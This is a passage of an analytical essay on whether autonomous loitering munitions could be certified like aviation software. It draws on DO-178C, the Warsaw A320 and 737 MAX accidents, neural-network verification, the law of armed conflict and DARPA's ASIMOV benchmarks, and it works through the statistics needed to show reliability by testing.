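| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the pilots have armed the spoilers, and their outcomes differ. Tests 1 and 3 isolate the effect of weight, and tests 3 and 4 isolate the effect of the spinning wheels. If the programmer had typed "and" instead of "or", the spoilers would have stayed shut in test 1 and the tester would have found the mistake.

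Under modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a decision with *n* conditions generally needs at least *n* + 1 tests, compared with 2ⁿ to try every combination. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) note in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that avionics software has included decisions with more than 36 conditions. At 100 tests a second, trying every combination of 36 conditions would take almost 22 years, while MC/DC might need only 37 tests.

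Good test coverage cannot reveal that a requirement is wrong. In September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway at Warsaw. Its spoiler logic was much like the example, except that both main landing gears had to carry weight. One gear touched down well before the other, and the wheels slid on the water without spinning up, so the software kept the spoilers shut for about nine seconds, as its requirements specified. The aircraft, which had also landed too fast and too far along the runway, ran off the end, and two people died.

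### Rigour is not a failure rate

DO-178C governs how carefully software is developed but does not measure how often it will fail. Meeting all 71 objectives does not show that the code fails less than once in a billion hours, and no practical test programme could run long enough to show it. Rushby calls it a conundrum that the hazard assessment limits failure rates while DO-178C requires only evidence that the code is correct.

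Rushby connects the two by asking how likely it is that the software contains any dangerous flaw at all. In simplified form:

P(failure) ≤ P(flawed) × P(failure, if flawed)

Nuclear regulators assume that protection software is flawed and require enough random testing to show that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000 demands. Aviation regulators in effect assume that any flaw would cause a failure, and rely on the software having none. Rushby doubts that DO-178's methods alone can justify that confidence. He estimates from known incidents that recent aircraft software failed about once in ten million hours, or more often. If the extensive testing of complete aircraft had already reduced the chance that a flaw causes a failure to one in 1,000, the chance that the software is flawed would be about one in 10,000. This rough calculation suggests that the software standard is useful but cannot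 explain aviation's safety record on its own.

The standard also assumes that software should not make the aircraft unsafe if it correctly implements its requirements, an assumption Holloway had to infer from the text. This is true only if other engineers have already found the hazards and written the right requirements. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, reconstructed the standard's argument for the FAA and likewise concluded that the standard relies on a separate safety process. Rushby reports that essentially all known failures of flight software came from bad requirements and none from programming errors. So even with careful programming, a weapon's developers would still face the hardest part of the work, writing a complete, testable requirement for a lawful target, which nobody has yet done.

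### The rest of the safety system

Redundancy protects aircraft against some of the mistakes that development assurance misses. Copies of one program share its mistakes, so engineers sometimes use different programs as well as extra hardware. Airbus gave the A320 two types of flight-control computer, from different manufacturers and with separately written software. Mechanical parts, alternative modes of control and trained pilots also protect the aircraft.

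In 2005, a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 made manoeuvres that nobody had commanded, after a software error allowed a navigation unit to use data from a failed accelerometer. According to New Electronics' *Meeting critical aerospace requirements with DO-178B*, the testers had not considered all possible input conditions. Certification had failed to prevent the error, but nobody was killed. The pilots regained control and landed, investigators traced the fault, and the FAA ordered airlines to replace the software.

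Rushby considers this habit of learning from accidents and incidents one reason why certification works. Investigators publish their findings, and committees use them when they revise standards. Airliners also resemble one another, and major innovations arrive in generations 10 or 20 years apart, which leaves time to update the standards. The regulator is independent of the manufacturer, although the FAA relies heavily on company engineers to check compliance on its behalf. Rushby acknowledges that this looks like a conflict of interest but notes that company engineers may know their systems better than outsiders do. He also worries that manufacturers have outsourced software to firms without a tradition of safety work.

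Long service provides evidence that laboratory tests cannot, but even a huge fleet's record is not enough by itself. Rushby, in *Explaining Certification*, calculates that 100 million hours of flying by the A320 family would, without other evidence, support a claim of no better than about one catastrophic failure per 100 million hours. Those hours are useful because next year's flights will mostly resemble last year's. A weapon used for an hour at a time against an enemy who changes tactics would accumulate experience slowly, and each change would make that experience less useful as evidence.

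### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down because a sensor wrongly indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle.

Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, made its nose rise too easily in some manoeuvres. The software corrected this by moving the horizontal tail. In Boeing's original design, MCAS acted only when the aircraft was both at a steep angle to the air and under high acceleration, and it could move the tail by about 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended it to low speeds, where it could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time without checking acceleration. The aircraft had two angle sensors,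 but MCAS used only one on any flight.

If one bad sensor could crash the aircraft, the rule against single failures should have made this design unacceptable. But Boeing's hazard assessment rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major rather than catastrophic, because the company assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and stop it with a familiar procedure. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by triggering MCAS without the sensor failure that would cause it in service. In the accidents, the faulty sensor also made the control column shake and set off airspeed and altitude warnings, so the pilots had to diagnose several problems at once.

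The Indonesian crew's manual did not describe MCAS. The Ethiopian pilots had received instructions after the first crash and cut the power to the tail's motor, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the tail back by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

MCAS did what its requirements specified, so better coverage testing would probably not have prevented either crash. Boeing's mistaken belief about pilots led it to rate the hazard too low and therefore to accept a single sensor. In 2011, Rushby wrote that nobody had attributed a passenger crash to a software error. That is still true after the MAX crashes only if "software error" excludes code that correctly implements bad requirements.

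The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors. Under its guidance, manufacturers verify that pilots will recognise a warning and can respond in time, using simulator or flight tests where necessary. If the warning is recognisable and the workload reasonable, manufacturers may assume in their analysis that the pilots respond successfully. The 2024 edition of the guidance also emphasises documenting pilots' response times, as Congress required in a law passed after the 737 MAX crashes.

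Regulators and Boeing corrected the design only after the second crash. Regulators grounded the fleet, which stayed out of service for 20 months in the United States. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors, act only once for each event and leave the pilots enough control to overcome it.

People who certify a loitering munition could make a similar mistake by assuming that commanders will always have recent reports about the search area.

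### Why learned components strain the model

A neural network learns from examples instead of following rules that programmers write for each case. Developers show it labelled images, and a training program adjusts millions of numbers, called weights, until the network's answers mostly match the labels. Developers can still write requirements for the whole network, such as "recognise a tank under a net", but nobody can trace such a requirement to an individual weight or a particular piece of code.

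Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which measures how thoroughly tests exercise a program's logic, is also much less informative for neural networks. The code that runs a network mostly repeats multiplications and additions, so a few images may exercise nearly all of it. The network's mistakes lie in its weights. Developers could retrain a tank detector to detect cats without changing a line of the code that runs it.

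Training data partly replaces written requirements, and gaps in it are hard to notice. If it contains no wheeled carriers in snow, reviewers won't see the omission as a missing line in a specification. A research project for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) examined whether training data represents the conditions of use, whether a network will perform well on new data, and whether small disturbances will upset it. EASA's proposed W-shaped development process extends the traditional V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through tests. The W adds steps in the middle for preparing data, training the network and checking what it has learned.

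By 2026, regulators had made progress on rules for AI in aviation but had not completed them. An EASA concept paper offers guidance for Level 1 systems, which assist people, and Level 2 systems, which work in a team with them, but not for Level 3 systems, which act largely by themselves. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, partly to meet the EU AI Act's requirements. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation and plans for a second proposal in 2026 applying the framework to particular areas of aviation.

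The engineering standard has taken longer than planned. SAE International, an engineering-standards body, and EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019 to write guidance for machine learning in aircraft systems, designated both ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE opened a draft for comment in August 2025. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but *Annual Report 2025* (EUROCAE, 2026), issued that month, still listed the standard as under development. EUROCAE has scheduled supporting material for June 2027, including a study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

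*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), by American researchers, identifies autonomous flight control and collision avoidance as promising uses of AI but concludes that people remain unsure how to certify them confidently. A proposal to certify a weapon that uses machine learning "like an aircraft" therefore relies on a process that aviation is still revising for such systems.

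### Proving properties of the ACAS Xu networks

For some neural networks, formal verification offers stronger evidence than testing. Engineers use a program to prove that a property holds for every input within a stated range, rather than trying examples. The best-known case in aviation is an early neural-network version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

The system originally chose its advice from a table of more than two gigabytes. Researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than three megabytes. Each network takes five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five options (no turn, a weak turn left or right, and a strong turn left or right), and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

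In 2017, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues published Reluplex, a method for checking these networks. Each network contains 300 simple units that output zero for a negative input and pass on a positive input unchanged. Specifying which units pass on their inputs reduces the network to linear equations, but there are 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns. Reluplex avoids checking them all by adapting the simplex method, a standard technique for solving linear constraints, so that it considers a unit's two cases separately only when necessary.

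To prove a property, the researchers used the solver to search for an input that violated it. If the solver showed that no such input existed, the property held throughout the stated range. The researchers proved that when another aircraft was close ahead and flying towards the drone, none of the 42 networks they checked would rate "no turn" as the best option. They also proved that one network would advise a strong right turn when an aircraft approached nearby from the left. Some other checks ran out of time, and some found inputs that violated the property being tested.

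These proofs cover only the stated property and range. The one about oncoming aircraft, for example, applied only to distances between 1,500 and 1,800 feet and to a single piece of advice, whereas avoiding a collision takes a series of decisions while both aircraft move. In 2022 Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed whole encounters with the early networks and found cases that ended in collision, even though they assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns and another aircraft flying straight, all of which should have made the task easier. Proofs can also miss errors caused by rounding in real computers.

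Verification tools have improved since Reluplex. Researchers have compared them in an annual competition since 2020. Leading tools can now solve the standard ACAS Xu problems in seconds, where Reluplex sometimes took hours. They use graphics processors to calculate limits on a network's outputs, and they split difficult cases into smaller ones. Some can handle image networks with millions of weights.

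Even with a faster solver, engineers must define the property they want to prove. They can define "close ahead" by distance and angle, but nobody can specify every combination of pixel values that shows a tank. Researchers working on images usually prove something narrower, such as that no slight change to the pixels of a particular photograph will alter the network's answer. Such a proof is useful against small disturbances, but it does not show that the original answer was right, and it does not cover the same vehicle seen from another angle. For the loitering munition, engineers could more readily prove that the software never authorizes an attack when its navigation system places the target outside the 10 km square, but they could not prove in the same way that it recognizes only enemy vehicles.

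### What a weapon could borrow from aviation

A munition can often stop safely by abandoning its search and coming down in an empty field, whereas an airliner whose software shuts down still needs something or someone to fly it. Designers can therefore use a runtime monitor, a component that checks the munition's system while it operates and stops it when it crosses a limit. Rushby explains that such monitors can turn a dangerous malfunction into a mere loss of function. However, a simple monitor can check a boundary or a timer much more reliably than it can check whether a vehicle is an ambulance. The table makes the same distinction between ordinary flight functions and target selection for the other supports that aviation relies on.

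| Support in aviation | Position of a target-selecting weapon | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard assessment | Could acquire | Engineers can rate failures such as attacking an ambulance, but they have no agreed way to assign probabilities to battlefield situations |
| Traceable requirements | Has for navigation and timing; lacks for target selection | Nobody can trace a network's weights to a full description of a lawful target |
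| Independent checking | Could acquire | People outside the development team can review the data, tests and code |
| MC/DC | Could acquire for conventional code | Covering a network's code reveals little about what it has learned |
| Formal verification | Could acquire for limits on area and time | Recognition of vehicles has no complete mathematical specification |
| Redundancy | Could acquire in part | Extra sensors help, but networks trained on similar images may share mistakes |
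| Pilots who can intervene | Lacks once contact is lost | The commander cannot correct an attack or pass on new information |
| Independent regulator | Generally lacks; could acquire | Armed forces usually approve their own weapons, but a state could create a separate authority |
| Accident investigation | Could acquire in part | Recorders and inquiries would help, but wreckage, witnesses and records may be out of reach or secret |
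| Long, relevant service record | Lacks for new weapons | Missions are short, and both the surroundings and the enemy change |
| Surroundings that do not adapt to defeat the system | Lacks and cannot acquire in war | An enemy has reasons to search for conditions that the testers missed |

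## Turning the rules of attack into requirements that can be tested

A tester needs to know the right answer before the test. A tester who flies the munition over a parked tank can mark the result only because somebody has already decided that the munition should attack it. Engineers can write all the right answers for an airliner's ground spoilers in a small table. The law of armed conflict gives attackers rules, but its drafters wrote them for people to apply. Before anyone can test a weapon against one of these rules, somebody has to translate the rule into a target profile and then into a pass-or-fail criterion.

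The landmine is the simplest example in *Target profiles* (2020), a paper by Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on weapons reviews. The people who lay an anti-personnel mine want to hit enemy soldiers, but the mine's target profile may be anything that presses on it with more than 10 kg. If testers put that much weight on a hundred mines and all of them explode, the mines have passed perfectly, even though they would also explode under a child. An anti-vehicle mine that needs 150 kg has a narrower profile, but a school bus still fits it.

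### Attacking only military objectives

Under Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A camera cannot apply that definition, so the munition's designers would first narrow it to enemy armoured vehicles, which are military by nature. They would then choose a profile, such as a tracked hull, a turret, a hot engine and a classifier score of at least 90 per cent. The test requirement might be that, over desert in daylight, the munition must select at least 95 of every 100 armoured vehicles and at most one of every 1,000 other vehicles.

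Testers can score this criterion because they parked the vehicles themselves, but it leaves out parts of the legal rule. It does not require the tank to belong to the enemy. Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed tanks of the same types, so an outline does not reveal whose tank it is. The criterion also does not require the attack to offer a military advantage. A burnt-out tank may keep its outline, but destroying it again usually achieves nothing. Requiring a hot engine would exclude most wrecks, but also any tank waiting in ambush with its engine off.

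Article 36 describes this as a general trade-off. A narrow profile misses some intended targets, while a crude one also matches other things, so it requires stricter control over where the weapon operates. If a weapon attacks anything with a hot engine, for example, a commander who wants to destroy armoured vehicles has to know that civilian cars also fit the profile.

### Sparing people who have surrendered or cannot fight

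The protocol also forbids attacks on people who are in the enemy's power, who clearly express an intention to surrender, or who are too wounded or sick to defend themselves. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. Because the munition is built to find vehicles, its designers would need another profile for the people in and around them.

A camera can detect raised hands, a white cloth, open hatches or a crew walking away from a tank. Article 36 (2019) calls such features "proxy indicators", because the law protects people who intend to surrender or can no longer fight, and a sensor records only shapes and movements. The designers might require the munition to break off its attack if it detects someone with both hands raised within 30 metres of the vehicle. Testers could check this with actors, and would know the correct response because they had told each actor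 whether to surrender.

A real crew does not know which signs the munition recognises, and may not know that it is overhead. But an enemy who learns the criterion could hang a white sheet on every tank. If designers made the munition ignore white sheets, it could attack crews who meant to surrender. Two crews can look identical and intend different things, so a sharper camera would not solve the problem, although watching for longer might. A soldier who is unsure can order a crew to walk forward and see whether they obey, but the munition can only circle and watch for up to an hour.

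### Refraining when the harm would be excessive

An attack is unlawful if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Estimating the harm is partly an engineering problem. Software can count people in the open, though people indoors are much harder to count. It can also predict how far fragments will fly, and testers can compare the prediction with measurements.

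The military advantage of an attack depends on the state of the battle. Suppose that at nine o'clock a tank covers the only bridge open to a battalion, and a family is sheltering in the house beside the tank. By ten the battalion has crossed elsewhere. The munition's camera would record the same picture at both times, yet an attack might be lawful at nine and unlawful at ten, so a tester could not mark the munition's decision right or wrong from the picture alone. A commander could enter a value for the tank before launch, but that value might be out of date by the time the munition found the tank.

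Participants in a workshop held by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute also argued that some rules require judgments that depend on context and that nobody can translate into technical indicators (SIPRI, 2023). However, states seem to agree that existing law lets people use autonomous functions to support such judgments, within limits.

Some engineers are working on how to combine ethical scores before anyone has agreed how to measure them. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, assume that acceptable measures exist and leave the measurement of proportionality to future work. They would leave to the commander any principle that nobody can measure. They give illustrative scores for two scenarios in which a force might use an autonomous weapon. A higher score for force protection means a stronger military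 reason to attack, and a higher score for proportionality means the attack is more likely to be permissible.

The first scenario scores 15 for force protection and 4 for proportionality, and the second scores 8 and 10. One formula gives the two attributes weights of 0.54 and 0.46, which makes the first scenario more suitable for the weapon, by 9.94 to 8.92. Another formula, which takes account of an expert's expectations, gives weights of 0.07 and 0.93, which makes the second more suitable, by 9.86 to 4.77. The second scenario ranks higher whenever the weight on force protection is below 6/13, or about 0.46. More simulation cannot show whether the weight should be above or below that value, because the weight represents how much protecting one's own troops should count.

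The formulas weight each attribute by how much its scores vary. Akay and colleagues explain that casualties should count for less if they are high in every scenario, because they then do little to distinguish one scenario from another. That may be reasonable for sorting test cases, but it would be a perverse rule for deciding whether to attack. Akay and colleagues assume that a human decision-maker has already built each attribute's importance into its scores, and they conclude that human judgment has to enter the process. The method therefore still depends on a person's value judgment, made when the attributes are scored.

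### From missiles to people

A profile can capture much more of the legal rule for some types of target than for others. The table lists the types from easier to harder.

| Target | What a sensor can measure | What the measurement leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming missile | Speed, height and course | Occasionally, whether the object is an aircraft |
| Emitting radar | Frequency and pulse pattern | Who is near it, and where it is once it stops transmitting |
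| Tank | Outline, heat and movement | Which side it belongs to, whether it still works, whether its crew is surrendering |
| Truck | Outline, heat, markings and route | What it carries and for whom |
| Person | Clothing, posture, movement and objects in the hands | Whether the person is a fighter, is taking part in the fighting, or is surrendering or wounded |

The order depends on more than how hard the objects are to see. A good classifier may recognise a truck as easily as a tank, but a tank is a military objective by nature, whereas a civilian truck becomes one through its use. Trabucco and Heller divide the decision to spare a truck full of building supplies into four steps: recognising that it is a vehicle, that it is a truck, that it is civilian, and that it carries supplies for civilian construction rather than, for instance, ammunition. Better cameras help with the first three steps.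 They may not be enough for the fourth, because a tarpaulin may hide the cargo, and even visible bags of cement could be going to a school or a bunker.

Autonomous weapons are currently used mostly against targets that are military by nature, and an operator can nearly always intervene, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The ICRC considers generalized target profiles poorly suited to objects that become targets because of how they are used. It also wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people, whose legal status can change just before a strike.

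The tanks that the munition targets are in the middle of the table. Testers can measure much of what matters about a tank, but the right answer can differ for two vehicles that look the same if their owner, condition or crew differs.

### What a formal proof can guarantee

A formal proof about the munition's software, like those for the ACAS Xu networks, would cover every input in a stated range. Suppose the specification allows an attack only if the classifier score is at least 90 per cent, the software detects nobody within 50 metres, the target is inside the 10 km square and the hour has not run out. Engineers could prove that the control software never releases the weapon unless all four conditions hold.

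The munition could still attack an armoured ambulance that scores 93 per cent, or a tank beside a house full of people whom the camera cannot see. The proof would remain valid in both cases, because it shows only that the software follows the four written conditions. One of these is that the software detects nobody, which can be true when people are present. The mistake is in the conditions, and no proof can establish that they were the right ones.

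Formal proof used to require so much specialist work that developers reserved it for small, critical programs. Albon (2025) reported in *DARPA touts 'formal methods' for nipping cyber disasters in the bud* that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wanted the armed forces to make more use of the resilient software tools it had developed. As of 2026, AI systems can write many proofs, and a separate program checks each step, so engineers do not have to trust the AI's reasoning. As proofs take less work, it makes sense to prove more of a weapon's conventional software correct, including the code for its timers, boundaries and abort commands.

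Making proofs easier to produce also helps a little with the specification. Engineers can ask an AI system to look for requirements that contradict each other, or for situations that satisfy every requirement and still look wrong. People often recognise a bad outcome that they would not have thought to forbid. But a formal search can use only the terms in the specification. If the specification describes vehicles by size, heat and outline, the search will never identify an ambulance as a problem case, because nothing in those terms distinguishes it from a troop carrier. An AI system could suggest adding the category, but somebody would still have to decide how a sensor should recognise an ambulance and what the munition should do when the identification is uncertain. Bad requirements already cause nearly all known failures of flight software, so easier proofs mainly remove errors that were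 already rare in the best-engineered systems.

### DARPA's ASIMOV programme

The most ambitious attempt to make ethical requirements testable is DARPA's ASIMOV programme. Its call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), asked researchers to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to handle it. The programme builds benchmarks and simulations but no weapons. By December 2024 it had seven contractors, including Lockheed Martin, RTX and the University of New South Wales, where Akay and colleagues work.

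The method starts from the Department of Defense's five principles, which require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Researchers divide each principle into attributes, then into behaviours, and finally into observables that a computer can record during a simulated mission. Suggested observables include detecting an object, staying out of a prohibited zone, estimating collateral damage and following the commander's intent. The weapon's software has to expose its intermediate steps so that testers can tell whether the weapon failed to detect a civilian or detected one and attacked anyway.

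The scenarios become harder as the programme proceeds. Early ones may add more forces, reduce communications or change the rules of engagement, and later ones may include perfidy, such as a false surrender. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, including some from Lockheed Martin, describes one scenario in which a drone finds an enemy convoy inside an approved kill zone. A hospital stands to the west, an apartment block to the north and a taxi to the south. The drone would score 0 if the proposed use is illegal, 1 if it meets the legal minimum, and higher for better performance. A military lawyer defines the minimum.

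The benchmark's correct answers come from lawyers who considered each scenario beforehand, so it measures how closely a weapon's decisions match theirs. This works well when nearly every competent lawyer would give the same answer, and a weapon that fails such cases should not enter service. If lawyers disagree about a case, such as a convoy beside a hospital, testers can leave it out, but then the test omits the cases that most need judgment. If they use one lawyer's answer instead, the weapon passes or fails on a disputed opinion.

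DARPA also set numerical targets for the benchmarks themselves. Coverage, the share of situations that a benchmark can assess, should rise from 80 to 95 per cent between the two phases. Repeatability, or whether the score stays at the correct level when a scenario varies slightly, should rise from 68 to 95 per cent. A fair test needs consistent scores, but their soundness also depends on how well someone has judged which level is correct.

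*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a benchmark of this kind. The paper credits DARPA funding without naming ASIMOV, but it uses the programme's method, and some of its authors work for Kitware, one of the seven contractors. It divides the five principles into 135 observables. In one test, a drone passes if it detects a vehicle, with a confidence above 35 per cent, in at least half of the camera frames in which the vehicle is visible. The law contains no such numbers, so the test's designers have to choose them.

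Diller and colleagues then tested a simulated four-rotor drone that searched for targets such as a mobile radar. The 215 test configurations varied the drone's approach, the concealment of targets, and the number and closeness of civilians. The drone classified military and civilian objects well and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets close to bystanders, even in easy configurations, a fault that a test of only recognition and mission success would have missed. The team concluded against deploying it where civilians are likely to be present.

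The drone failed a criterion based on distance from bystanders. Testers can measure distance, and it is a useful warning sign, but whether harm is excessive also depends on the size of the explosion and the value of the target. Using a small weapon near civilians may therefore be lawful if the target is important, while a large explosion may be unlawful even farther away if the target is trivial.

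The score can also mislead if it is read without the confidence figure. Each observable the system passes earns the difficulty rating of its conditions, and the lowest rating in a group becomes the group's score. Failed observables are left out. In the team's worked example, a system that passes three observables scores 30 with 100 per cent confidence. On the next run it fails the easiest one, so its score rises to 50 while its confidence falls to about 67 per cent. An official who looked only at the score would think the system had improved.

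DARPA's programme page, *ASIMOV*, lists aims but no results. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said in DARPA (2024), "We don’t know if what we’re trying to do is even possible". Critics told The New Republic that ethics is not quantitative and that weapons manufacturers should not be defining it. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor and visiting scholar at DARPA, saw value in finding out more definitively whether a computer can capture ethics. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which concerns AI systems that support military decisions, treats benchmarks as necessary but insufficient, because they cannot settle what counts as lawful or anticipate everything a system may do in real conditions.

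### Gaps in the rules soldiers follow

Defenders of certification can reply that soldiers' instructions are incomplete too, because rules of engagement cannot list every situation. If armies accept gaps in a soldier's orders, it seems unfair to demand a complete specification for a machine.

People who write orders for soldiers can leave some gaps on purpose, using words such as "reasonable" and "excessive", because they expect soldiers to work out what those words require in each situation. A designer who writes a target profile can't rely on anyone to interpret it during an attack. The munition will apply the profile to accept or reject every object it detects, including objects that nobody considered when writing it.

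Suppose the order is to destroy armoured vehicles approaching a bridge, and a tank appears with a dozen villagers clinging to its hull. Even a soldier who has no instructions about passengers on tanks can notice that the case is unusual, think about what the order was for, and ask the commander or let the tank come closer. If the soldier fires anyway, an investigator can ask why. An autonomous munition will take the villagers into account only if its target profile includes a check for people on the hull.

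Designers can narrow this gap by making the munition hold fire whenever an object looks unfamiliar. This is a sensible default, but it works only if the software detects the unfamiliarity, and an armoured ambulance may look exactly like the vehicles in the training images. Designers could also make the rules quicker to update. SoldierMod describes a DARPA project called CODORD, which aims to let people change a machine's rules by speaking to it or uploading a revised document. That would help when a commander knows about a change and can still reach the munition, but in the example the munition may be out of contact, and nobody at headquarters knows about the villagers.

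Soldiers do not always use these abilities well. Trabucco and Heller cite research showing that people identify targets less accurately when they do several things at once, like a tank gunner who must find targets, work the gun and listen to the commander. Soldiers in combat also tend to assume an unknown vehicle is an enemy because they expect to see enemies. Asking for help can also fail, as it did for the two A-10 pilots near Basra.

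To fill a gap in the rules, a soldier also needs time to think and information beyond what the machine has reported, either from seeing the scene or from asking a colleague. In *Autonomous Weapons and International Law*, Ford considers the operator of a warship's Aegis combat system, who approves attacks on targets the system has selected, using only the data it supplies. Ford asks whether such an operator contributes anything beyond pressing a button.

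## How many tests a claim of reliability needs

Suppose officials have agreed on a criterion like the one proposed earlier, that the loitering munition may select at most one of every 1,000 vehicles that are not targets. Testers must then show that the munition meets it. A few dozen trials without a mistake are not enough, because a munition that errs far too often can easily produce the same result.

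### What a clean record supports

Assume that the munition has the same probability *p* of wrongly selecting a vehicle in every trial, and that the result of one trial does not affect the next. Its chance of completing *n* trials without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 per cent, it has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 trials cleanly. So if testers see 300 clean trials, either the error rate is below about 1 per cent or the munition has had the kind of luck that comes at most one time in 20. Statisticians call that 1 per cent the 95 per cent upper confidence limit. To find it for any number of trials, they look for the error rate at which a clean record would have exactly a 5 per cent chance:

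(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Three hundred trials without a failure support a limit of 1 per cent, and 3,000 support the 0.1 per cent limit that the criterion requires. Drug safety specialists use the same "rule of three". If no patient in a trial suffers a particular side effect, they put the upper limit on its risk at three divided by the number of patients, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

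One error raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, because the calculation must now use the chance of seeing at most one error. Two errors raise it to about 6.3/*n*.

| Errors seen | Trials needed for a 1 per cent limit | Trials needed for a 0.1 per cent limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 300 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | About 470 | About 4,700 |
| 2 | About 630 | About 6,300 |

A munition that meets the criterion can still fail the test. One that errs once in 2,000 vehicles, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error. If it errs once in 10,000, the chance rises to 74 per cent. Developers therefore have to build a munition that errs much less often than required, or pay for a longer test that allows a few errors.

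Developers also cannot repeat a short test until the munition passes. A munition with a 1 per cent error rate that is put through the 300-trial test 14 times is more likely than not to pass at least once. Developers will normally change something after each failure, which makes another attempt reasonable, but if the change did not work, the new attempt only gives the munition another chance to pass by luck.

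### Why nobody can test for a billion hours

By the rule of three, engineers would need about three billion failure-free hours to show by testing alone that a system meets aviation's one-in-a-billion target. One aircraft flying continuously would take about 340,000 years to log those hours, and a fleet of 1,000 would take about 340 years.

Two papers from 1993 explain why better statistical methods do not remove the problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. They calculated that testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000.

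Engineers could try to shorten the wait by studying how fast a program improves as they remove its faults. Butler and Finelli did this with data from an earlier experiment, in which the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. They assumed, generously, that the trend would continue to the target. Programmers would then have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years, because failures become rarer as the program improves. The same calculation for five other programs gave between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

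In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in the testing of a real command-and-control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time between failures grew less than fourfold. They also warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in the repair is to run the software for a long time afterwards. Retraining a munition's neural network to fix one error can change its output for many other images, so a cautious tester would restart the count of tests from zero.

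Another shortcut is to build several versions of a program and use the majority output. If three versions each fail once in a million runs and their failures are independent, at least two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli accept this calculation but not the assumption of independence. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. To show that joint failures are rare enough, testers would have to test for them directly, which again takes far too long.

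Littlewood and Strigini explain that software versions written independently by separate teams may still fail together, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose a munition attacks only if two separately trained networks agree that a vehicle is a tank. One civilian truck in ten is hard to recognise, and each network mistakes 10 per cent of the hard trucks for tanks but none of the easy ones. Even if the networks err independently on the hard trucks, both will mistake 1 per cent of them, or one truck in 1,000 overall. A designer who assumed independence across all trucks would expect only one in 10,000, because each network errs on 1 per cent of all trucks.

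Their simplest result concerns a system that has run without failure for a period *t*₀. If an assessor has no other information about it, the chance that it will run for a further period *t* without failing is:

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure therefore has only an even chance of running another thousand without one. If the munition completed 300 one-hour flights without failure, there would be a 25 per cent chance of at least one failure in the next 100 flights, which a force might launch in a single day.

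These limits do not rule out testing for weapons, because a munition need not meet aviation's standard. Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, since protection against the enemy also matters. Ashmore (2014), of the British defence laboratory Dstl, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which concerns driverless cars, accepts that operational testing alone cannot establish extreme reliability but finds that statistics can give enough confidence when requirements are less strict.

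Butler and Finelli also describe an exception that may help with testing weapons. If a system makes decisions rarely and testers can check each one quickly, they can test it much faster than real time. With one decision a day and a tenth of a second per test, the testing time falls from a million years to 1.3 years. A munition that examines a few dozen vehicles an hour is slow in this sense, and a computer can run its software on recorded images very quickly. But somebody has to supply the images and establish the right answer for each, and Butler and Finelli note that checking answers often takes longer than running the program.

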